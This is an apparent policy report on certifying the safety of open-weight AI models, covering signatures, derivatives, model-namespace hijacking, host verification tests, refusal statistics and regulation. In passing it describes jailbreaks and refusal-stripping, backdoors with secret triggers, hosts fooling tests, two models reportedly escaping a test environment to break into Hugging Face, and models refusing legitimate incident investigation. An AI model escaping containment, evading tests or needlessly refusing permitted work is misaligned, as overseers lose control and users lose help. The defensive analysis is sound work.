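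But a signed claim can still be false, and a careless certifier's signature passes the check as easily as a careful one's. The coalition expects users to stop trusting a signer who makes false claims. That remedy again relies on reputation, and TRUSTe's reputation took years to reflect its conduct. Someone who steals a signing key can also sign malicious models, so the OpenSSF tool supports certificates that expire soon after use.

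### What happens to compressed copies

Any edit to a certified model breaks its link to the mark, which solves the problem of people copying a safety badge along with the rest of a model card. A host such as Hugging Face could check the signature automatically when someone uploads a model and hide the badge if the files don't match it.

Harmless edits break the link too. People often compress a model just to run it on cheaper hardware. Because a hash can't show how much a file has changed, the check fails in the same way whether someone has rounded the weights slightly or trained all the refusals away.

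The simplest solution is for the developer to make the popular compressed versions itself and submit them for testing with the original. Otherwise, the certifier could approve a compression method. If the compression program always produces the same output from the same input, anyone can run it on the certified original and get a file whose hash matches one the certifier has already published. A match proves that nobody changed the model except by compressing it. The certifier would still have to test the compressed version once, because compression itself might weaken the model's refusals.

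No recipe can cover fine-tuning on private data. A hospital that trains a certified model on its own discharge notes produces weights that nobody else has tested, so the mark can't apply to them without a new test.

### When an account name changes hands

Programs usually fetch a model by its name and don't check a hash. On Hugging Face, the name combines the publisher's account name with the model's title. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that these names can mislead people who download models, because anyone can register an account name after its owner deletes the account.

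If the owner deletes the account, programs that use its models stop working and somebody will probably investigate. A transfer is more dangerous. Suppose a company buys a small developer, moves the developer's models to its own account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new account, so the programs still work. If a stranger then registers the old account name and uploads a model with the old title, the redirect stops and programs download the stranger's model instead, with no interruption to alert their users.

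Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI, a service that lets customers run models from Hugging Face. Google put a green check mark beside models after verifying that they would run on the service. Some of these models came from accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the account names and uploaded a model containing hidden code. When Vertex AI ran it, they gained access to the environment hosting the model. They did the same on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, and also found thousands of open-source projects vulnerable to the same attack.

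A safety mark attached to a name could fail in the same way as Google's check mark, which was never a guarantee of safety. After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose accounts had disappeared, and it now removes their check marks. Saraf and Balassiano advise developers to request one exact version of a model or keep their own copy. A mark tied to hashes would also expose the substitution if the user's software checked the mark each time it loaded the model.

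### Finding undeclared derivatives

A certifier that discovered a flaw in a model would want to find its derivatives, including those whose makers hadn't declared their origin. Comparing hashes wouldn't identify them, because it shows only whether two files are identical.

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, looked for traces that modification leaves behind. They studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face, where more than half of the fields for license and modification method were empty. Their method uses the tags on a model's page and the names of the settings in its configuration file. People who adapt a model often remove general settings and add ones specific to their task, and a program can learn to recognize these patterns. It predicted the type of model correctly 97.7% of the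 time. The researchers also predicted how each derivative was made, such as by fine-tuning or compression, which increased the number of modification chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788.

The method relies on parent links that Hugging Face already records, so it is better at showing what happened between parent and child than at identifying an unknown parent. It also doesn't examine the weights, so someone could try to hide a model's origin by removing the tags and renaming some settings. A certifier could use a suspicious match as a reason to investigate, much as users did when they noticed DeepSeek's design in Rakuten's configuration file, but would need stronger evidence before accusing anyone. Comparing the weights would be harder to fool but would take more computing.

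### Checking a model that someone else hosts

Many customers never receive the model's files. They send requests to a hosting company and have to trust that it is running the model it advertises. In a draft internet standard, Sharif points out that a signature on a model's files doesn't cover the answers a hosted model gives, and proposes linking each answer cryptographically to a specific version of the model.

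Moonshot took a more practical approach by testing hosts of its Kimi models from the outside. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* describes an earlier version of the test, which was meant to help customers choose a host by performance as well as cost and speed. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains why Moonshot expanded it. Users had reported strange test scores, many of which came from incorrect settings. Moonshot then compared its own service with other hosts and found widespread differences. Customers couldn't tell whether a bad answer came from a problem with the model or with the host.

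The resulting Kimi Vendor Verifier has six checks:

| Check | What the host's version has to do | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Enforce the required settings | Settings that change the model's answers |
| OCRBench | Read text in images, in a five-minute test | Broken image handling |
| MMMU Pro | Answer questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
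| AIME2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems at length | Memory faults and damage from compression |
| K2VV ToolCall | Call outside tools at the right time and in the right format | Small errors that build up when a model works as an agent |
| SWE-Bench | Complete programming tasks as an agent | Failures over a whole job |

A host has to pass the first check before going on to the others. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes how one testing tool runs this check. The tool sends short requests asking the model to say "OK", some with the correct value for a setting, such as the one that controls randomness, and others with a forbidden value. The host should accept the correct values and reject the forbidden ones. A request that times out doesn't count as a rejection, so an unreliable host can't pass by accident.

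Running all six checks one after another took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 chips each. It published all the tests except SWE-Bench and said it would maintain a leaderboard of hosts' results. Like the Kubernetes conformance test, this gives hosts that value their customers a reason to fix faults.

The verifier tests whether a host's version performs like the original, but none of its six checks measures safety, including whether the model refuses harmful requests. A host could remove the refusals and probably still pass, because removing them seems to reduce a model's abilities only slightly.

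A certifier could add a check to the verifier that compares how often the host's version and the original refuse the same requests. It would also have to keep the host from recognizing the test, because a dishonest host could send test requests to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. The implant maker PIP similarly prepared for audits it knew were coming. The certifier could make such cheating harder by testing without notice from ordinary customer accounts. Preferably, the certifier would not be Moonshot, which sells its own hosted version of Kimi and competes with the companies it ranks.

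### What a refusal test can prove

A model that refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in a certifier's test could still comply with the next one. The test covers only a sample of possible requests, and the model can answer the same request differently on another try.

If a model complies with a fraction *p* of requests like those in the test, the chance that it refuses all of 1,000 independent ones is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. If the model refuses all 1,000, the certifier can therefore say with 95% confidence that it complies with less than about 0.3% of such requests. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer.

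The last column of the table shows what the highest remaining failure rate would mean for an attacker who tries 1,000 times.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |

A hospital might accept a 0.3% failure rate, since its staff will rarely ask for anything harmful. But an attacker with the weights can ask as many times as he likes without anyone noticing, and may need only one useful answer.

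The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real requests. A thousand rewordings of ten requests mostly measure how the model handles those ten, and attackers look for requests the test left out. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned good safety grades in ordinary use, but every model tested became less safe against prompts designed to get past its safeguards. A model could refuse 1,000 plainly worded requests and still fail most of the time against techniques like those Anthropic used on GLM-5.3. The certifier would therefore need to test attacks separately and name the ones it tried.

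A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests, so the test also needs harmless requests that the model should answer. Safety results don't transfer to derivatives, so the certifier would have to test the model again after any retraining.

### How long it would take to test derivatives

Testing 1,000 derivatives at 15 hours each would take 625 days on one setup like Moonshot's. To finish in a month, a certifier would need 21 such setups, or 336 chips. Testing all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face would take a single setup about 5,600 years.

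These figures show the scale of the problem, but they can't be used to estimate what a safety mark would cost. Moonshot's checks measure the performance of a very large model, and some require long answers. Asking a small model 1,000 harmful questions would probably take much less time. But a serious safety test would need skilled people to look for new ways past the safeguards, and the 15 hours don't include their time.

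The work of certifying models for a voluntary mark is manageable because the mark needs to cover only models whose makers apply. The certifier could give every applicant a short test and save a longer one for popular or highly capable models. If the short test were too easy, the mark could attract weak models, as TRUSTe's seal attracted untrustworthy websites. Most makers of free derivatives would probably never apply, so even a successful mark would leave most models without it.

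### Who should certify, and who should pay

An independent body would have to own the mark, because American law doesn't let the owner of a certification mark sell the goods it certifies. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops tests for AI, argues in its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to the Financial Stability Board, that evidence is more credible when it doesn't come from the company selling the system, and that a neutral body can spread the high cost of building good tests. MLCommons isn't completely detached from the industry, since many of its more than 125 members are leading technology companies.

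Applicants usually pay for certification, which gives a certifier a reason to be lenient. Charging the same fee whether or not a model passes would help a little, but a strict certifier could still lose applicants to an easier competitor. Large buyers such as hospitals and banks could instead share the cost of testing the models they want to use. They would want accurate results, and makers of free derivatives wouldn't have to pay. But these buyers would have little reason to fund tests of whether a model helps people attack strangers, so those tests might need public funding.

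The letter also recommends limiting each claim to a defined use and a particular version of the system, and giving it an expiry date. A certificate for the imaginary model Larkspur might state that the version with certain file hashes refused all of 1,000 plainly worded requests for help with weapons or hacking in March 2027, and that the result expires after six months. This is less attractive than a badge reading "safe", but a buyer could check it and a competitor could prove it false.

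### Withdrawing a mark

A certifier needs a way to withdraw a mark if somebody finds a serious flaw. A digital signature alone doesn't provide one, because it still passes the mathematical check after the certifier withdraws its approval.

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes signed certificates with an expiry date and a status that the issuer can change. The issuer would publish each withdrawal so that regulators, insurers and operators all saw the same record. Each certificate would cover a complete deployment, including the model's intended use, the actions it may take, and the people and controls that can stop it. In high-risk settings, the system would have to reach a minimum score in every category, so good record-keeping couldn't make up for weak human control.

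For open-weight models, the user's software would have to look up the certificate's current status. A hospital might run its model on a network with no internet connection and never learn that the certificate had been withdrawn. An expiry date would limit how long the hospital could rely on the old result, but the model would keep working after that date, and nothing would force the hospital to replace it.

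### Whether the mark should cover tampering

A safety mark based only on a model's behavior at release would not show buyers how easily someone could change that behavior. A good grade for the original GLM-5.3 would have been accurate, but it would have done little to reassure anyone worried about misuse, because people soon posted versions without its refusals.

A safety mark would be more honest if it reported resistance to tampering as a measurement rather than a pass or fail. Enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so no open-weight model could meet a strict requirement, and a lenient one would encourage people to think the safeguards were permanent. The certifier could give a skilled team a fixed amount of computing power and data to tamper with the model, then publish how often it still refused harmful requests and what dangerous tasks it could perform. OpenAI's tests of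 gpt-oss before release were similar, although an independent certifier would have more credibility.

The tampering result should appear separately from the ordinary refusal score because the two matter to different people. A hospital administrator mainly wants to know how the model behaves as supplied, though she would also benefit from knowing whether harmless fine-tuning makes it less safe. Potential victims of an attack need to know how the model behaves after someone deliberately modifies it. The tampering result would also need an earlier expiry date, since a new technique for removing refusals could quickly make it obsolete.

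### What the existing schemes certify

AILuminate, which MLCommons released in December 2024, comes closest to a safety test for models. KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate, an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs* reports that the benchmark uses more than 24,000 prompts in twelve categories of harm, and that developers don't see them in advance. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), a model earns the top grade, "Excellent", if at least 99.9% of its answers are safe, which would allow 24 unsafe answers in 24,000. The lowest grade goes to models that give harmful answers at least three times as often as a reference based on two small open-source models.

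MLCommons acknowledges that the first version of its AILuminate benchmark tested only a single question and answer at a time, in English. A model that gives unsafe answers after a long conversation could therefore still score well. The OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* notes that testers can apply the benchmark either to a bare model or to a system with added filters. This difference is crucial for open weights, because a good grade earned with a filter doesn't apply when someone runs the weights without it.

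AILuminate's grades are not a certification mark. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced plans, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, for a risk label that would summarize the results for non-specialists. In its July letter, MLCommons mentioned the safety tests it had launched but not the label.

AIUC-1 is already in use, but it certifies AI agents, systems that use a model to carry out tasks. Schellman (2026) became its first authorized auditor in February. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says an auditor must review the agent's code, settings and logs, and that the agent must then be tested with thousands of hostile prompts. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a company that sells AI agents, says a certificate lasts 12 months and requires new technical tests at least every three months. The Cloud Security Alliance lets certified companies display the mark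 in its public registry.

This scheme would help a hospital administrator buying a finished product, because auditors would examine the agent she would use, including any fine-tuned model inside it. It doesn't certify the weights for anyone else, so a second company building on the same model would need its own assessment. Schellman also says the organization behind the standard helps applicants find and fix weaknesses. That could make products safer, but it also gives the organization an interest in seeing applicants pass, so the auditors' independence matters more.

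The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages its AI. MLCommons points out that the standard sets requirements for procedures and governance but doesn't specify measurements to show that a particular model is acceptably safe. A company could be certified and still release a model with weak refusals. Responsible Care had the same limitation.

*Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that Britain's Department for Education would run a certification scheme for technology used in schools. The proposals cover AI tutoring tools, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). There is no equivalent for AI models in general. The previous government published the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), but *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business,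 Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed a lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten critical gaps. Another was weak protection against irreversible releases.

| Scheme | Status | What it covers | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate benchmark | In use | A model, or a system with its filters | Need their own test |
| AILuminate risk label | Announced as a plan in February 2026 | Would summarize benchmark results | Not mentioned in the plan |
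| AIUC-1 | In use | A particular AI agent and the practices behind it | Covered only inside the agent that auditors assess |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | In use | An organization's management of AI | Not tested |
| UK education technology certification | Announced in November 2026 | Products for schools | No certificate for the model itself |

In August 2026, Chae and colleagues suggested that sites such as Hugging Face could award verification badges and make well-documented models easier to find. They also proposed signing model cards cryptographically and having the sites copy information about a model's origins to its derivatives. This would address a gap in existing schemes by letting buyers see where a derivative came from even if its maker hadn't included the details.

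Open-weight models need better documentation. Of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues studied, 498 had a model card but only 376 had any safety-specific information, and the most popular models weren't documented any more thoroughly than the rest. They want model cards to describe concrete tests and known failures, and they suggest independent audits to discourage companies from reporting only flattering results. But a badge for good documentation could mislead people if they took it for a safety mark, because a maker could earn it by removing a model's refusals, naming the original and publishing accurate test results.

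## Who can make a safety label compulsory?

Most makers of free derivatives would never apply for a voluntary safety mark. They would have to take it seriously if a gatekeeper, such as a host, cloud provider, payment firm, buyer or regulator, refused products without it. Gatekeepers have made labels hard to avoid for phones and electrical goods. They already refuse some AI models, but usually because of how a model is advertised or which country it came from, and seldom because it failed a safety test.

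### Why phone makers follow Google's rules for Android

Google publishes the core code of its Android phone operating system mostly under Apache 2.0, so any manufacturer may modify it and sell phones that run it. But Google controls the Android name and its own apps, including the Play Store, where most users get their software. To use either the name or the apps, a manufacturer must build a device that meets a published list of requirements and passes a free set of automated tests. To use the apps, it must also sign a contract with Google and pass further tests.

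Google's apps give it more leverage than the Android name does. Amazon sells Fire tablets that run a modified Android without the name or the apps, but Amazon had its own app store and plenty of books and films to sell. Huawei found it much harder to do without Google's apps. In 2019, American trade restrictions cut the company off from them for new phones, though it could still use the free code, and its sales outside China fell steeply. Later restrictions on chips also hurt Huawei, but phones without the Play Store were hard to sell in Europe under any name.

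Manufacturers that want the Play Store must meet Google's security requirements, such as encrypting the user's data, as well as its compatibility requirements. Customers therefore get encryption even if they have never thought about it. The invoice programmer could get a model with safeguards in the same way, if the model's developer could withhold something that sellers badly wanted. Few open-weight developers have anything like the Play Store. Moonshot's exemptions for customers of its certified hosts come closest, but Moonshot hasn't tied them to safeguards.

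The power to make a label compulsory is easy to abuse. Google used to require manufacturers that wanted its apps to promise not to sell any device running an incompatible version of Android. A Google manager wrote in a 2010 email, which came out in a lawsuit, that phone makers could see the company was "using compatibility as a club". In 2012 Acer canceled the launch of a phone with Alibaba's operating system after Google objected.

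In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for that promise and partly for making manufacturers install its search app and browser. Google argued that incompatible versions would split Android into systems that couldn't run the same apps. The Commission found no credible evidence that those versions would have been unable to run them. In 2022 the EU's General Court upheld most of the decision and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. An AI developer that made its own safety test a condition of access to a popular service could expect competitors to be just as suspicious, but it could defend the condition better if an independent body had written the test.

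### How electrical safety marks became hard to avoid

No general federal law requires an American toaster to carry the UL mark. Insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories in its early years because they had to pay for electrical fires, and others later came to rely on its tests in their own rules. States and cities adopt versions of a model electrical code, and their inspectors usually look for a recognized laboratory's label before approving installed equipment. Federal workplace rules require many electrical products to have approval from a recognized laboratory, and UL is one of several. Large retailers often ask for test reports before stocking a product, since a customer could sue them over a fire.

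These gatekeepers also protect people who didn't choose the product, such as a tenant whose neighbor buys a cheap charger. An insurer that covers the whole building cares whether the charger is safe, even if the neighbor doesn't. The company behind AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents, is trying something similar by offering insurance for agents that meet its standard. That could give businesses a financial reason to use certified agents, but someone who runs a private model to write attack code won't buy liability insurance.

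New York City made a voluntary UL standard compulsory after batteries in electric bikes caused deadly fires. Since September 2023, shops there may sell an electric bike only if an accredited laboratory has certified it. According to the fire department, deaths from lithium-ion battery fires fell from 18 in 2023 to 6 in 2024, but the number of fires stayed at roughly 270 a year. The city also ran a safety campaign, so the law may not account for the whole fall in deaths. The law also could do little about the uncertified bikes that people already owned.

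### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face could do a lot to make a safety label matter because so many people get their models there. Its content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. Hugging Face doesn't treat every model without refusals as one of these, and Stokel-Walker points out that removing safeguards doesn't prove someone designed the model for an attack.

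Hugging Face took down the GLM-5.3 derivative whose title advertised it for offensive hacking in early October 2026. The same maker's other version was still up a month later, though users had to accept conditions before downloading the files. A different maker described its GLM-5.3 derivative as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed that the model had written working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not the others.

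One removal isn't enough to show why the company acted. But if it objected to the title, the maker could upload the same weights under a vaguer one. A host that judges models by their descriptions gives makers a reason to describe them less honestly. The hospital administrator would then lose a useful warning, while anyone could still get the weights.

Malware is easier to judge, because a scan can find a hidden program without anyone guessing the maker's intentions. Hugging Face disabled the five malicious files that a researcher found there in November, but Faisal reported that one copy was still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models.

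Stokel-Walker thinks enforcement matters even more now that NVIDIA has bought Hugging Face. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, explains that NVIDIA gains when more people run open-weight models because they use its chips to do so. That gives NVIDIA a reason to keep the catalog large. But it also sells to governments and big companies that could press it to enforce the policy more strictly, and it has much more to lose than an independent website if a model from its catalog is used in a serious attack.

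### How payment firms changed Civitai

Civitai, the site where Hawkins and colleagues counted celebrity models, changed its rules in 2025 under pressure from companies that handle its payments. In April it banned several kinds of extreme sexual content and tightened its rules on images of real people. Its card processor, uncomfortable with AI-generated sexual content, still cut it off in May. Days later, Civitai banned all models made to imitate real people. It told users it needed the ban to continue talks with new payment partners, and also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

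The payment firms got a whole category of these models off the site within weeks, which Stable Diffusion's license had not done. They didn't have to go to court, because they could stop processing the site's payments.

In July 2025, 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number of celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The two counts don't cover exactly the same things, and nobody knows how many copies went to private servers, but the ban probably made many of these models harder to find.

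Card companies can influence only sites that need their services, and they act on their own concerns. Sexual images of real people threatened the companies' reputations, but they might not notice a free model that is good at hacking, and they have no means of testing one.

### Cloud providers and corporate buyers

Many businesses get open-weight models from a cloud company's catalog, and the cloud company can decide what to include. When Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 model to its Azure catalog in January 2025, it said it had tested the model's safety first. That May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the company didn't let its own employees use DeepSeek's app, which sent data to China. Microsoft could still offer the model because it ran its own copy of the weights.

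A cloud company could require a recognized safety certificate for every model in its catalog. But cloud companies also rent out bare computers, on which customers can run any weights they like. Many customers would refuse to let the company inspect what they run, and without inspection the requirement would cover only the catalog, which is the more convenient option. That might be enough for the invoice programmer, who will take the first cheap model in the catalog.

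Liability would give hosts a stronger reason to ask for certificates. The White House once considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped the plan.

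Companies that buy AI products can also put conditions in their contracts, but so far price seems to matter more to them. A seven-month investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee found that American businesses chose Chinese open-weight models for their low cost, near-frontier performance and ease of customization. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor used the models for tasks such as customer assistance and coding. Buyers also can't require a label for a model they don't know they are buying, and the committees found that much of the use was hard to track because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

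### What governments refuse to buy

Governments are large customers and can refuse a product without banning it for everyone else. American lawmakers have used this power against models from particular developers. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* contains the text of the law now in force. Zhou described two broader proposals that were before Congress in October 2026.

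| Measure | Status | Who may not use the models | Which models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 of the 2026 defense act | Law | The Defense Department, and contractors working on its contracts | DeepSeek's, and those of companies linked to its parent, High Flyer |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defense bill | Proposed, as of October 2026 | The Defense Department | Those of at least ten Chinese companies, and derivatives of them |
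| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced October 1, 2026 | Federal agencies | Those of "foreign entities of concern", and software built on them |

The law covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek and doesn't mention derivatives, so it is unclear whether it applies to an American company's fine-tuned version. The Senate's bill would settle the question for the companies it lists by covering models derived substantially from a restricted one through fine-tuning, merging, compression or training on its outputs. Renaming such a model would not change its legal status, but a contractor would still need to find out where it came from.

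These measures are almost the reverse of a safety label, because they exclude a product for its ancestry, whatever its behavior. A Chinese model that an American hospital supplier had carefully retrained and tested could be barred, while an American model that refuses no requests would be allowed. A rule based on testing would be closer to a compulsory safety label. In May 2026, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the White House's cyber office was working on such a rule, which would have the Pentagon test AI models for safety before federal, state and local governments deployed them.

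### Legal duties for people who modify models

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that can pass to someone who modifies a model. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have applied to new releases since August 2, 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

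Providers of these models have to document them, summarize their training data and follow a copyright policy. The Act waives some of the documentation for free and open-source models, unless they are among the most powerful models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". Providers of the most powerful models also have to test them against attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

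The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a person who modifies a model as the provider of a new one if, as a rough test, the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification.

This test would miss nearly everyone who removes safeguards. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours, so a modification would have to use about 700,000 to meet the test. If a chip-hour costs $2, that comes to $1.4 million. The House committees put the cost of stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars. At the same price per chip-hour, $4,000 would buy 2,000 chip-hours, or about 0.1% of what it took to train the larger gpt-oss model.

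By contrast, the test could easily cover Cursor. Kimi accounted for about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much as Kimi's and nine times the Commission's threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model, Cursor would have to document its changes for European regulators, while somebody who removed Kimi's refusals over a weekend would have no obligations to them under this part of the Act. The Commission chose computing power because it is easy to measure and spares small developers, but computing power is a poor guide to how much a modification affects safety.

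The Act also gives a company the provider's legal duties if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, or if it substantially modifies one. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and some medical devices. Unlike trademark law, this rule makes the owner of the name responsible for how the system was built and tested. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product.

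### The dispute over open weights in July 2026

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios reported on July 20 that the Trump administration might restrict the most advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered several options the year before, including an official warning, rules to protect supply chains, and adding Chinese AI companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing their models without a license. Colleagues had blocked all of these, but some of those colleagues had since left the government.

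Supporters of restrictions worried about what a Chinese developer might have hidden in a model. On July 29, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Commerce Secretary to urge a ban on Chinese models for government agencies and contractors, and called American companies' growing reliance on these models a concern (Cotton 2026). Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors* quotes the letter's warning that models may contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances". If Cotton is right about auditing, a safety certificate wouldn't rule out a backdoor, because a model could pass every test and still misbehave when given a secret trigger.

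The House committees later compared the models to equipment from Huawei, which spread through American phone networks because it was cheap and then cost billions of dollars to remove. They also cited an attack on several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese tool for testing computer security, powered by a DeepSeek model.

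Opponents responded on July 24 with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It accepts that open weights carry distinct risks. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find flaws in weights they can inspect, and that open weights keep prices down and prevent a few companies from controlling AI. The signatories wanted protections tied to demonstrated harms.

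Companies on every side had clear commercial interests. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI did not sign at first, and one of its executives had warned of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). But Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing". By August 3, the letter had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI and Google.

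Anthropic didn't sign the letter. It said in July that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that forbidding American businesses to use them would do nothing about misuse, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The attack in South Korea supports this argument, because such a ban would not have affected it. But Anthropic also rejected the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Someone might use a capable model to make a dangerous virus quickly, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

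Anthropic proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models before release, open or closed. That would be the closest thing in the dispute to a compulsory safety label, but Anthropic conceded that it would work only if China took part. The company would benefit if the tests delayed its open-weight competitors, though its own models would have to pass them too.

The administration has left open models alone for now. In August it completed a framework under which companies could voluntarily submit closed models for government review. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that, according to its text, the framework does not restrict open models after their release. By mid-October, Zhou had found no broad ban on Chinese models in the American commercial market.

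### The risks of giving gatekeepers more power

Whoever controls a compulsory label can decide who may compete. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source rivals. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* warns that restrictions would push startups toward a handful of companies that could set their own prices. It also says the research it reviewed found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's tests, in which simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards but not Claude's. Its argument about competition is stronger. Electrical safety labeling offers a partial remedy. American workplaces can accept a label from any recognized laboratory, so no single certifier can shut a manufacturer out.

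Small developers would struggle to pay for the same tests as a large company. Anthropic would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. That would help developers who train small models from scratch, but a student who compresses GLM-5.3 has a model about as capable as the original. A rule based on capability would require the same tests of her as of Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3. A rule based on computing power would exempt her, but also anyone who removes the model's refusals. Regulators could ease the problem by approving standard compression methods in advance.

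Some lawful work also depends on models that refuse less. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* reports that Hugging Face asked Claude models to help investigate, but they refused much of the work because it looked like hacking. The company then used NVIDIA's compressed version of GLM-5.2, which gave it useful information. If hosts had removed every model that would analyze an attack, Hugging Face would have had more trouble understanding the one on its systems. A rule could exempt such work. The defense act's ban on DeepSeek, for example, allows waivers for scientific research and security testing, though an independent researcher would have more trouble getting one than a military laboratory would.

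A gatekeeper cannot block access to a file that someone already has. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that a government directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its hosted models in June 2026. The same order to an open-weight developer would leave every downloaded copy working. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggested that a ban on such models could be nearly impossible to enforce for this reason.

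Governments have more power before a developer publishes the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at the right chokepoints. The Chinese government controls an important one. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions of its own, including on open-weight models. Blocking a model's release would prevent people abroad from removing its safeguards, but also from using it for legitimate work.
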